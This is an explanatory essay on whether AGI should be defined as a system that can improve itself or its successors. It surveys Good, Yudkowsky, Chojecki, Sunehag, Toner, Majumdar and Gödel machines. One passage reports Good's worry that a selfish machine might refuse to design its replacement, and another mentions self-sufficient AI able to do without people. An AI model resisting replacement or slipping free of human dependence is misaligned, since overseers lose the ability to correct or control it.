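# Artificial general intelligence defined as a system that can improve its own capabilities

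## The terms and the origin of the idea

Artificial general intelligence (AGI is the usual abbreviation) is artificial intelligence with broad abilities comparable to a human's. There is no general agreement on a more exact definition. Some people count a system as AGI once it can improve itself or build a better successor. That ability might be what makes a system generally intelligent, one of the many things a generally intelligent system could do, or a specialist's skill that a system could have while lacking much of what people can do.

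The usual name for the process is recursive self-improvement (RSI): AI helps produce better AI, which in turn is better at producing the next improvement. People use the phrase for three claims of very different strength:

- AI helps with AI research, for instance by writing the code for an experiment that a person has planned.
- AI does this research alone. It proposes, tests and applies the changes with little or no human direction.
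- Each improvement makes the next one come faster.

A model can write most of a laboratory's code while people still choose every experiment. Even in a laboratory with no people, each advance could be harder to reach than the last, so that progress held steady or slowed. The term "intelligence explosion" fits only when AI's own research drives a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability.

### How AGI got its name

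By the 1990s most AI researchers worked on programs for single tasks, and a program that could beat a chess grandmaster could do nothing else. In about 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts at something broader, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought this too provocative, since narrow AI is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that he did not love the phrase but liked the other suggestions less. He also avoided the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", because philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed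 unfair to chess programs that played well.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already written of "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about the military dangers of new technology. He meant systems that could replace human brains in work such as running a factory or planning a battle.

The book came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Goertzel and Pennachin. Its preface contrasts AGI with "narrow AI", programs for specific tasks like playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving cars. AGI, "loosely speaking", meant systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. This description includes self-understanding but not self-improvement. The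 editors also preferred their term to "human-level intelligence", because human abilities are so uneven that the editors saw no good way to compare a very unhuman system with humans.

Most later definitions went back to the human yardstick anyway. The best known are these:

- OpenAI, in its charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- Google DeepMind: AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's wording, in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, is close to this: human-level capabilities across a broad spectrum of cognitive skills.
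- François Chollet, who devised the ARC reasoning puzzles: intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had.

These definitions pick out different systems. A model trained at enormous expense on every occupation, until it outperformed people at most of them, could qualify under OpenAI's wording and still do badly by Chollet's measure, because its skill came from extensive practice. The page *Artificial general intelligence* from IEEE, the engineers' association, is closer to Chollet's view and emphasizes learning efficiently and carrying knowledge into new settings without retraining. Companies also move away from their definitions over time. OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in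 which AGI has a smaller place.

None of the three definitions mentions self-improvement. AI research is cognitive and economically valuable work, so a system that met OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's definition could probably do much of it. But these definitions cover only "most" such work, so an AGI could meet them and still be bad at AI research. This is one reason people dispute whether self-improvement should be the test.

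### Good's argument

The idea that machines might design better machines is more than thirty years older than the name AGI. Alan Turing was close to it in 1951, when he wrote that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a line that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, includes in a timeline of early arguments. The version everyone quotes is by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. It takes up a few lines of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), most of which is about how the brain stores meaning. Set out in steps, it runs:

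1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

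Step 3 follows from the first two more or less by definition, and it yields one round of improvement. Call the first ultraintelligent machine M1, and suppose it is the best that people can design. M1 is a better designer than people are, so given similar resources it can design a better machine, M2. The explosion in step 4 also requires M2 to design a machine better than itself, M3 to do the same, and so on. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because M2 may be only slightly better at design than M1 while facing a harder problem.

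The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AI. Yampolskiy (2015) recounts in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that Chalmers could then argue by induction that a first system that builds a slightly better one leads, after enough generations, to superintelligence.

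Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, also gives a simple example in which gains run out. A program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. The program now finds the same improvements faster, but it is no better at finding new ones. Yampolskiy distinguishes this ordinary self-improvement from the recursive kind, in which a system "gets better at getting better". Good's argument gives no reason to expect one pattern over the other, and whether the gains grow or shrink with each round depends on quantities that Good did not try to measure.

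In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined that a machine with the gifts of an exceptional person could start the process of machines designing better machines, whereas his 1965 definition requires one far beyond anybody. Engineers would first build a machine with no more potential than a small lizard. A far more expensive one might match a human baby, and for only slightly more money they could reach the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it "its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In 1965, Good guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence for the figure.

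Good considered objections to his idea. One was that a selfish machine might refuse to design its replacement, and he answered that it could be allowed to improve itself gradually instead, for example by becoming larger. The idea therefore covered both systems that change themselves and systems that build successors from the beginning, and Good treated the choice between them as a detail. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not. An editor of the 1962 volume added in a note that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would spend a very long time on them.

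Good expected an ultraintelligent machine far too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and he later forecast that one would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century (reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). These errors suggest he misjudged the engineering, but they are only weak evidence against his argument that such a machine could design a better one, because nobody has yet built one to test it.

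### Seed AI

Good's machine can improve machines because it is already so intelligent. In a 1966 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, instead expected self-improvement to come first. He thought programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement" would set off a fast kind of evolution, and that what people call intuition and intelligence would appear along the way.

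In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999), a self-taught AI theorist, proposed building a "seed AI", a system "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself to increase intelligence". It would use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and so on until it passed human ability. He wanted it finished by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought the best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb and had done well at game-playing and chip design. In this plan, the builders specify self-improvement from the start and hope that it produces high intelligence.

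Yudkowsky soon became more careful. His fullest account, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), was a chapter for the book that Goertzel and Pennachin were then calling "Real AI". The chapter defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement", but most of it is about general intelligence, which Yudkowsky now described as the prerequisite for self-improvement. A weak system understands little about any complicated design, including its own, so the programmers would do nearly all the improving in the early stages. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". The builders would therefore have to plan for self-improvement from the start, but wait for it until the system was fairly intelligent.

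He also described four levels at which a system might understand its own code. At the lowest, it can rewrite code without changing the method, as compilers already do. At the second, it can replace one method with another that serves the same purpose. At the third, it can invent and test new methods. At the highest, it can devise a process that adds to its intelligence as a whole and fit that process in with the rest. Yudkowsky made clear that a system able to invent a method would not necessarily invent a better one than its programmers had.

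Yudkowsky's most useful distinction in the chapter is between weak and strong self-improvement. His example of the weak kind is human culture, which grows faster and faster because knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, although the brains doing the work have stayed about the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains also improve whatever is doing the improving. Yudkowsky argued that nothing in nature works this way, and concluded that the growth of human culture cannot be used to predict whether a seed AI would improve exponentially, or faster or slower than that.

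Later summaries tend to leave out this caution. *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, describes an AGI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention and would probably begin with minimal intelligence. The entry therefore calls the system an AGI because of what it could become, even though it would start out far from able to outperform people at most valuable work.

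### What there is to improve in a current model

Good expected a vast artificial neural network that would learn from experience "by means of positive and negative reinforcement". This is closer to today's systems than an AI that edits its own source code.

A current model is a neural network, which is a long series of arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as the next piece of an answer. The model's weights are the numbers that determine the result. A large model can have hundreds of billions of them, and nobody writes them by hand. The code that defines the network is short by comparison, and reading it reveals very little about what the model can do.

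Training sets a model's weights, which start out random. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in code. Automatic checks or other graders score the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. After that, developers usually freeze the weights, so answering questions doesn't improve the model unless someone uses the record to train it further.

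Ordinary software around the model gives it instructions, lets it run programs or search the web, stores notes for it between steps, and may run several copies of it on one job. Changing this software can make the system much more capable without changing any of the model's weights. The software is source code, so a model can rewrite it.

All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments. For training, engineers have a rule of thumb:

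$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Running the finished model takes about $2N$ operations for each token, or 200 billion in this example. (The rule assumes that the model uses all its weights for every token. Many large models use only some of them, and for those $N$ is the number in use.)

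Models improve through better methods as well as more compute. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new training method reaches last year's score with a quarter of the operations, efficiency has risen fourfold. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so a developer with three times the compute and four times the efficiency can train a model that would have taken twelve times the original compute under the old method.

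Better methods come mostly from experiments, since theory rarely predicts which change will help. Researchers train two small models, one with a change to the data, the network or the training procedure and one without, and compare them. They then test the promising changes on larger models, where some stop working. An AI system might supply the ideas, code and judgment for this work, but it would also have to obtain the compute.

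Yampolskiy would not count extra compute as recursive improvement. He argues that a system does not get better at improving itself by adding more of the memory it already has; it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. This distinction is less clear for neural networks than he suggests, because more compute also allows more experiments, which can lead to better methods. His argument about the word "self" is stronger. If each version replaces most of the previous version's code, little of the original remains, so he suggests thinking of a system that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. This fits current practice fairly well. When a model contributes code, data or ideas to the next training run, the result is usually a new set of weights, and the contributing model is unchanged.

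## Self-improvement as the test of AGI, and objections to it

Few people define AGI as a system that can improve itself, but many more treat self-improvement as a sign of AGI, a route from AGI to superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at almost everything), or something an AGI would go on to do.

The most explicit definition comes from *Practical AGI definition for builders*, by the AI vendor Ability.ai, which describes AGI as "a self-improving, opinionated system with persistent memory" that can work toward a set goal. To pass, the system has to take a vague instruction, make a plan, carry it out, remember the result and do better next time. Ability.ai prefers this test because engineers can check it, whereas it considers comparisons with human intelligence untestable. But an assistant that keeps good notes on its past tasks might pass even if it can do only one kind of job.

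Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, makes self-improvement one requirement of AGI among several. Chojecki scores a system on ten abilities, including planning, memory and breadth, and combines them into a single capability score $C$ between 0 and 1. The "self-improvement coefficient" is

$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR}$$

where $R$ is the system's total spending on computing and other resources. So $\kappa$ is how much capability the system gains per unit of spending, through changes it makes to itself. Keeping $\kappa$ above zero for a week in one domain is the main requirement for "Self-Improving AI", level 2 on Chojecki's scale. "Full AGI" is level 4. There, $\kappa$ has to stay above a preset threshold across domains, and the system also has to match human professionals in every family of tasks. A system that did every job as well as a professional but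 never changed would therefore not be AGI, and neither would one that kept improving at a single job.

This has an odd consequence. $C$ can't rise above 1, so a system close to the maximum has little left to gain, and on a literal reading it could lose its AGI status by getting too good. (Chojecki also gives a rescaled version of the measure, which avoids the ceiling.)

Other writers come close to this definition without adopting it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What do I mean by artificial general intelligence* thought it implied that "the most important defining factor of AGI" was the capability for some form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), but this is the commenter's interpretation. Xu (2024) lists several earlier descriptions of AGI, including one in which human developers don't need to intervene in the system's source code after deployment. This description treats independence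 from developers as a mark of AGI, but a system could be independent by learning from experience, without changing its own code.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes self-improvement as one possible route from AGI to superintelligence. On this account, self-improvement can't also be what makes a system AGI. Good's argument also places self-improvement after AGI.

The usual tests for AGI do not require a system to improve itself either. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews proposals going back to Turing's imitation game and says there is no generally accepted test. The proposals include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, doing jobs that people do for pay, and working out the rules of new puzzles.

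### Four questions that separate the definitions

People who agree that a system "improves itself" can mean very different things by it. They differ mostly on what improves, who directs the work, how broad the gain is, and whether the improved system is better at making the next improvement.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort the research on self-improving AI partly by what changes. In the simplest case, only an answer changes: a model criticizes its draft and rewrites it, then starts the next task no better than before. Lasting changes can be to the model's weights, to the software around the model, or to the tasks and surroundings in which it learns. The last possibility is a change to what they call the improver, the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies all the other changes. They write one round of improvement as

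$$X_{k+1} = I_k(X_k;\, \Phi_k)$$

where $X_k$ is whatever is being improved in round $k$, $\Phi_k$ is the feedback, and $I_k$ is the improver. In ordinary self-improvement $X$ gets better while $I$ stays the same. For RSI, $I$ has to get better too, and Liu and colleagues stress that a series of better and better systems doesn't establish this.

Some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* applies it to models that learn as they go. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google was exploring whether models can "continue to learn out in the wild" after their training ends. A customer-service model that learns a company's procedures while in use would fit this looser meaning, but it wouldn't necessarily be closer to designing a better model.

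Some leading AI companies count any feedback from AI on model improvement as RSI, while others require AI to pursue that goal fully autonomously, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in the article that the weaker kind has been going on for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. He added that experiments in which AI models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements rather than big creative leaps.

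If the weak sense were the test of AGI, AGI would have arrived years ago, in models that were much worse than people at most work. This is a serious problem for the definition, though it may appeal to anyone who wants to claim they have achieved AGI. *The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns about this temptation. It says most people understand AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and expresses concern that new definitions will set a lower bar.

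Helen Toner, director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, says in TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* that using AI tools for AI research isn't enough to count as recursive self-improvement (RSI), because on the classic definition "there are no humans needed". The AI researcher Richard Socher, whose startup explicitly aims for RSI, similarly wants the whole process of coming up with research ideas, implementing them and validating them to be automatic.

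Even "no humans needed" could mean several things. TechCrunch describes three milestones proposed by Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR:

- Adequacy: AI could carry on doing research if all the humans left, though perhaps much less well.
- Parity: AI without humans is as good at research as humans without AI.
- Supremacy: AI without humans is better at research than humans and AI working together.

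Adequacy and supremacy could be far apart. A laboratory that kept producing slow, mediocre research after losing its staff would have reached adequacy, but its owners would want the staff back. People would still have something to add until the laboratory reached supremacy.

Most people who discuss self-improving systems don't mention how broad the improvement has to be, which is strange if the system is supposed to be generally intelligent. Chojecki does require improvement across domains, and *From AGI to ASI* considers an explosive transition more likely if systems can improve a wider range of their capabilities.

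Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement requires the improved system to be better at making improvements. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) counts a process as recursive only if its changes alter the improvement procedure or the range of changes that procedure can search. A system that repeatedly runs the same self-criticism prompt doesn't qualify. This requirement is still fairly weak, since a change could make the procedure worse.

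### A stricter criterion

The most careful criterion for recursive self-improvement is in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a mathematical paper from Google DeepMind about how much work tasks require. The paper defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the performance it can reach with a given amount of work and a fixed amount of outside information. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by "grind", or using a great deal of work. The criterion applies this idea to the task of producing a better system.

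Suppose system $t$ helps to produce system $t+1$. There is "positive recursive gain" if two conditions hold:

- System $t$ really contributed, so that changing some part of it would have changed how its successor came about.
- System $t+1$ can make a comparable further improvement with less work than system $t$ needed, or can make a larger one with the same work and information.

If $w_t(q)$ is the least work with which system $t$ can produce a successor that is better than itself by an amount $q$, then the first version of the second condition is

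$$w_{t+1}(q) < w_t(q)$$

For example, say a system needs 1,000 hours of computing to produce a successor that is 10% better than itself. If the successor can add another 10% in 800 hours, the gain is positive. If it needs 1,200 hours, the condition fails because the next improvement takes more computing, even though the successor is a better system. Each system has to improve on itself, so it isn't enough for the successor to reach the first system's old target with less computing.

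Sunehag doesn't count one such gain as RSI. The gains have to continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next. The sequence can't continue forever by making the same improvement in fewer and fewer steps, because a task that takes $w_0$ steps can be shortened at most $w_0 - 1$ times before it reaches the minimum of one step. A longer sequence therefore needs larger improvements at some point, or a different amount of outside information.

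The criterion doesn't depend on how fast progress is in calendar time. Progress can speed up even while each comparable improvement takes more work, if people add enough researchers and computers. Sunehag counts this kind of speedup separately. He also leaves self-improvement out of his definition of AGI, "the ability to perform all economically valuable human cognitive work".

### One model, several verdicts

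Consider a model that writes most of the code for its successor, while people choose the experiments and decide which changes to keep. This is close to current practice at the leading companies. Whether it counts as self-improvement depends on the definition:

| Definition or usage | What improves | Who directs the work | How broad the gain must be | Must the result be a better improver? | Does this model count? |
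|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI contribution, as ABC News reports it | The next model | People or AI | Not stated | No | Yes |
| Learning after deployment, in Axios | The model in use | Not stated | Not stated | No | Only if it also learns in use |
| "No humans needed", Toner in TechCrunch | AI systems | AI alone | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| Full AGI, in Chojecki | The system's model, behavior or workflow | Mostly the system | All families of tasks | No, a steady rate is enough | Partial credit for the changes, but not AGI |
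| RSI, in Sunehag | A successor | People can take part | Set by the choice of improvement task | Yes, along a sequence | Depends on what its successors can do |

Chojecki assigns partial credit by multiplying the measured gain from each change by an autonomy factor, which by default is the average of three numbers. The first is 1 if the system initiated the change and 0 if a person specified it. The second is the share of the edits that the system made automatically, and the third is the share of the checks that ran without human labels. If a person specifies a change, the system makes 90% of the edits, and 60% of the checks run without human labels, the factor is $(0 + 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5$, so half of the gain counts toward the system's score for revising itself.

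The most important disagreement in the table is between Toner and Sunehag. For Toner, a system doesn't qualify if people direct its improvement. Sunehag's criterion lets people stay involved indefinitely, as long as each system contributes and its successor makes improvements more efficiently. A fully automated laboratory whose improvements kept getting harder to make would meet Toner's condition but fail Sunehag's.

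Sunehag's verdict also depends on whose work counts. A coding model might halve the hours that researchers spend on each improvement while using ten times as much computing. The project will go faster if the researchers' time is what limits it. But if the measure includes the machines' work, each improvement may well take more work in total, in which case there is no recursive gain.

### Is self-improvement sufficient, or necessary?

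A system can improve itself and remain very narrow. The standard example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. As it improved, so did its opponent, which gave it better games to learn from, and it ended up far better than any person. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* doesn't count such systems as general, because they can't learn new tasks on their own outside their narrow scope. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but could barely write coherently.

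A defender of the definition could correctly answer that AlphaZero got better at Go but not at improving, since its training method did not change. The stricter definitions do exclude AlphaZero for this reason. But in one of Sunehag's own examples, a system gets better at improving with each round and is still about as narrow as a program can be.

The program in the example searches an unsorted catalogue for particular strings of 0s and 1s. It divides the entries according to their successive digits and keeps both groups each time, so that a later search can start from a group it set aside earlier. After each round, the program can find two more strings within a fixed amount of work, and each round takes less work than the one before. If someone undoes the first division made in a round, the next round takes as much work as that one did, which confirms that the reduction comes from what the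 program did earlier. The improvement continues for as many rounds as the example specifies, so the program meets the criterion, although it can only look things up.

The definition needs a restriction to avoid this, most naturally that the system must be able to improve AI systems with broad abilities. This work takes programming, mathematics, experimental design and judgment about which results to trust, so a system that could do all of it would probably be good at many other things. This kind of self-improvement would therefore be decent evidence of general ability, but not the same thing, because a system could be excellent at AI research and poor at negotiating, teaching or running a factory. A builder also doesn't need the abilities of what it builds. Natural selection produced the human brain without being able to do anything that a person can do. If a specialist in AI research built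 a successor that could do almost everything, it would be clearer to call the successor AGI and the specialist its builder.

People would also fail the test, since nobody can redesign their own brain, yet they are the usual example of general intelligence. One could reply that people improve themselves by learning, practicing and writing things down. But if improvements in knowledge count, the note-keeping assistant may pass too, and the test no longer identifies anything special. One could also reply that people are building AI that may surpass them, but this takes thousands of specialists and enormous amounts of compute, and a doctor who couldn't contribute to it wouldn't lack general intelligence for that reason.

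A model with fixed weights raises the same difficulty. If it outperformed people at most economically valuable work, it would meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without ever changing. It could still design a successor by writing the training code for a new model, but running that code would take a large amount of compute. If a system must actually have produced a better successor to qualify, the same model could be AGI inside a company with a data center and not AGI anywhere else. It seems more sensible to ask whether the model could produce one given the resources. But nobody can be sure of the answer without providing those resources, so the definition loses much of the practicality that makes it attractive.

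### Why defenders keep the test

The best reply to these objections is that the definition is meant to mark the point at which the pace of development may change, not to capture what intelligence is. As long as people do the research, progress depends partly on how many researchers there are and how fast they can work. That limit may disappear once AI does the research. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told ABC News that the important thing is that the process speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people.

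On this view, the usual definitions set the threshold for AGI in the wrong place. There is no obvious reason to expect a dramatic change when a model goes from outperforming people at 49% of valuable work to 51%. In Musser's article, Goertzel similarly concedes that "the human level is an arbitrary point."

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives this reply some theoretical support. It models AI research as a feedback process and finds that self-amplifying improvement begins at a "critical stability boundary", which doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. Below the boundary, a gain in capability leads to smaller further gains that die away, while above it the gains compound. If this is right, human-level performance is the wrong signal for predicting when progress will take off.

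But the same result counts against using the boundary to define AGI. The model describes a whole research system, which includes chips, staff and experiments as well as AI. Suppose two companies have copies of the same AI, but the first has a hundred times as much compute as the second. The first company might cross the boundary while the second does not, even though their AIs are equally intelligent. It would be odd to say that only the first company has AGI.

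The defenders have a good reason to watch for the change of pace, but a weaker one for calling it AGI, because faster AI research and general ability could each arrive without the other. A model could do most human work while AI research remained slow because experiments take time, or a fairly narrow research system could speed up progress years before any model was good at most jobs.

### Naming the milestone instead

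Toner proposes that people stop using the term "AGI". In a 2026 essay, she calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud", meaning that it covers many related ideas rather than one specific thing. She doesn't object to vague concepts in general, and thinks this one was useful when it was new, because every version of AGI was so far off that it didn't matter which one people meant.

AI progress has also been jagged. Models are superb at some things and surprisingly bad at others, so they satisfy some definitions of AGI long before others. If AI had advanced evenly, as once seemed possible, say from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human, a system would have satisfied all of the definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that serious people claimed that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

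In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. Without one, it's hard to say what evidence would show they were wrong.

Toner recommends that people who expect AI to bring a sudden change should name the milestone that would trigger it and explain why. She offers four examples:

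- Fully automated AI research and development, which could lead to an intelligence explosion.
- AI as adaptable as humans, which could lead to massive and permanent job losses.
- Self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else, and could do without them.
- AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status, which should change how people treat it.

Self-improvement is one item on this list, and it could occur without the others. AI that did all AI research might still rely on people to build its power stations, and it might have no moral status. Someone who calls all four "AGI" is likely to assume that evidence for one is evidence for the rest.

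She suggests that people who only mean that AI still has a long way to go say so directly, or use "superintelligence". That word is fuzzy too, but she thinks what it describes is far enough beyond current systems for the word to be useful, as "AGI" was 20 years ago.

This advice is persuasive, at least for the definition by self-improvement. "AI will do all AI research without human help by 2030" is a much clearer prediction than "AGI will arrive by 2030", and it makes it clearer why anyone should care. Some ambiguity remains, because Cotra's three milestones are all reasonable readings of "fully automated", and a company could reach the first long before the third. But people who disagree about those milestones are disagreeing about how fully one activity has been automated, while people arguing about AGI may have different activities in mind.

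Toner also reports Cotra's concern that phrases like "cognitive tasks" make people lose interest, and that people interpret them in very different ways. She therefore suggests concrete outcomes as well, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such an outcome would be hard to mistake, but it would come well after AI had automated its own research, so it's not much help to anyone who wants to prepare.

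### Can a system certify that it is general?

Another objection is mathematical. A self-improving system that is supposed to become AGI, or to build one, might need to check that it has succeeded. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no system can make this check in general, and concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement that rely on one are "ill-posed".

Majumdar starts from the idea that nobody can be general in the abstract. Whether an agent is general depends on a collection of tasks, on how often each task comes up, on how its work is scored, and on its budget of computing, time and other resources. Once these are settled, an AGI has to satisfy nine conditions. It must:

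- succeed at a large share of the tasks;
- adapt to a new task after limited practice;
- benefit from experience on earlier tasks;
- combine skills it already has;
- cope with small changes to a task;
- pursue goals without special reprogramming;
- make good use of tools;
- judge accurately how likely it is to succeed;
- stay within constraints such as safety rules.

Self-improvement isn't one of the conditions, although adapting to a new task is a limited form of it.

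The same agent can therefore be general for one mix of tasks and not for another. For example, an agent that does well at one task and badly at a second can pass if the mix contains only the first, but fails if it contains only the second. Likewise, a claim that a system has improved itself means little until someone says which tasks it has improved at, because it could easily get better at the tasks it tests itself on while getting worse at others.

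The argument about certification uses Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s about what programs can find out about other programs. Except in trivial cases, no program can examine the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether it behaves in a certain way. To apply this to AGI, Majumdar makes four main assumptions:

1. Every agent and every task has a finite description, and a program can simulate any of the agents on any of the tasks.
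2. Whether an agent is general depends only on its behavior, and not on how someone wrote its code.
3. Some agents are general and some are not.
4. The certifier always finishes and is right about every agent. It never approves one that isn't general and never rejects one that is.

Under these assumptions, Rice's theorem covers the property of being general, so no such certifier can exist. An agent can't contain one either, because anyone could then extract it and use it to judge all other agents.

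The fourth assumption is far stronger than a real developer would need. A company wants to know whether its current model, and perhaps the next one, is general, and the theorem doesn't rule out a correct verdict on a particular model. It also allows a cautious certifier that approves an agent only when it has proof and otherwise gives no verdict. Such a certifier would miss some general agents but would never approve one that isn't general.

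It is also doubtful that Rice's theorem applies to the agents Majumdar's definition covers, which have limited resources. The theorem is about programs that might run forever. If the list of tasks is finite, a program can compute the scores, and every run has to stop within a fixed time, then an examiner could in principle simulate the agent on every task and work out whether it passes. This might take far more computing than the agent has, so self-certification could still be impractical, but for reasons unrelated to Rice's theorem. The argument is stronger if the list of tasks is infinite, since no examiner could get through all of them.

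In practice, developers test models on samples of tasks. If a model would fail a tenth of the tasks in some collection, the chance that it passes all of 100 randomly chosen tasks is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Passing all 100 is therefore strong evidence, though not proof, that a model would fail less than a tenth of the collection. The evidence applies only to the collection the sample came from, so Majumdar's point about the mix of tasks does matter for real systems. A model might pass every test its developers thought of and still fail at the work people later give it.

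Most importantly, self-improvement doesn't require a system to certify its own generality. The system only has to detect, often enough, whether a change has made it better. Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve its measured performance on the tasks it has seen, and this is all that current methods try to do. Even the strictest design for a self-improving system, the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, requires less than Majumdar's certifier. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code if it can first prove that the change is beneficial. It would have to reject any good change that it couldn't prove to be good, but it wouldn't need to determine whether it was an AGI.

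## How an AI system can improve itself or its successor

*From AGI to ASI* describes three routes by which AI could produce better AI, and compares them with the ways humans became more capable:

- Better code and designs, which correspond to genes. AI writes better training methods, software or chip designs for the next AI systems.
- Better data, which corresponds to culture. A system's proofs, programs and notes save effort later, or become training material for its successor.
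- Better division of labor. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) specialize, and the group spends the resources it saves on further specialization.

Human genes change slowly, so most of humanity's recent gains have come from culture and cooperation. An AI system's code can change in minutes, so changes to the system itself could matter much more for AI than recent genetic changes have for people.

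### Rewriting code only after a proof

The strictest version of the first route is the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite helps. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes two programs that run side by side. One deals with the outside world, and the other, the proof searcher, looks for useful rewrites of any part of the software, including itself.

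The machine starts with a set of axioms. They describe what each instruction does to the hardware, what the initial software is, what the designers know about the environment, and what the machine should maximize. Typically this is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $t$ is the present, $T$ is the end of the machine's life and $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$. The proof searcher generates new programs together with attempted proofs about them. It runs a new program only once it has proved that

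$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep the current software})$$

If the machine keeps its current software, it continues to search and may find a better rewrite later. The proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal". It is optimal only relative to the axioms and search method that the machine started with.

A short proof may be enough to justify a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to install. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some good rewrites cannot be proved to be improvements.

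The practical obstacles are probably worse. To prove that a coding assistant would do better with a new tool, the machine would need axioms about what users will ask for and how a network with billions of weights will react to the tool. Nobody knows how to write these axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent in another.

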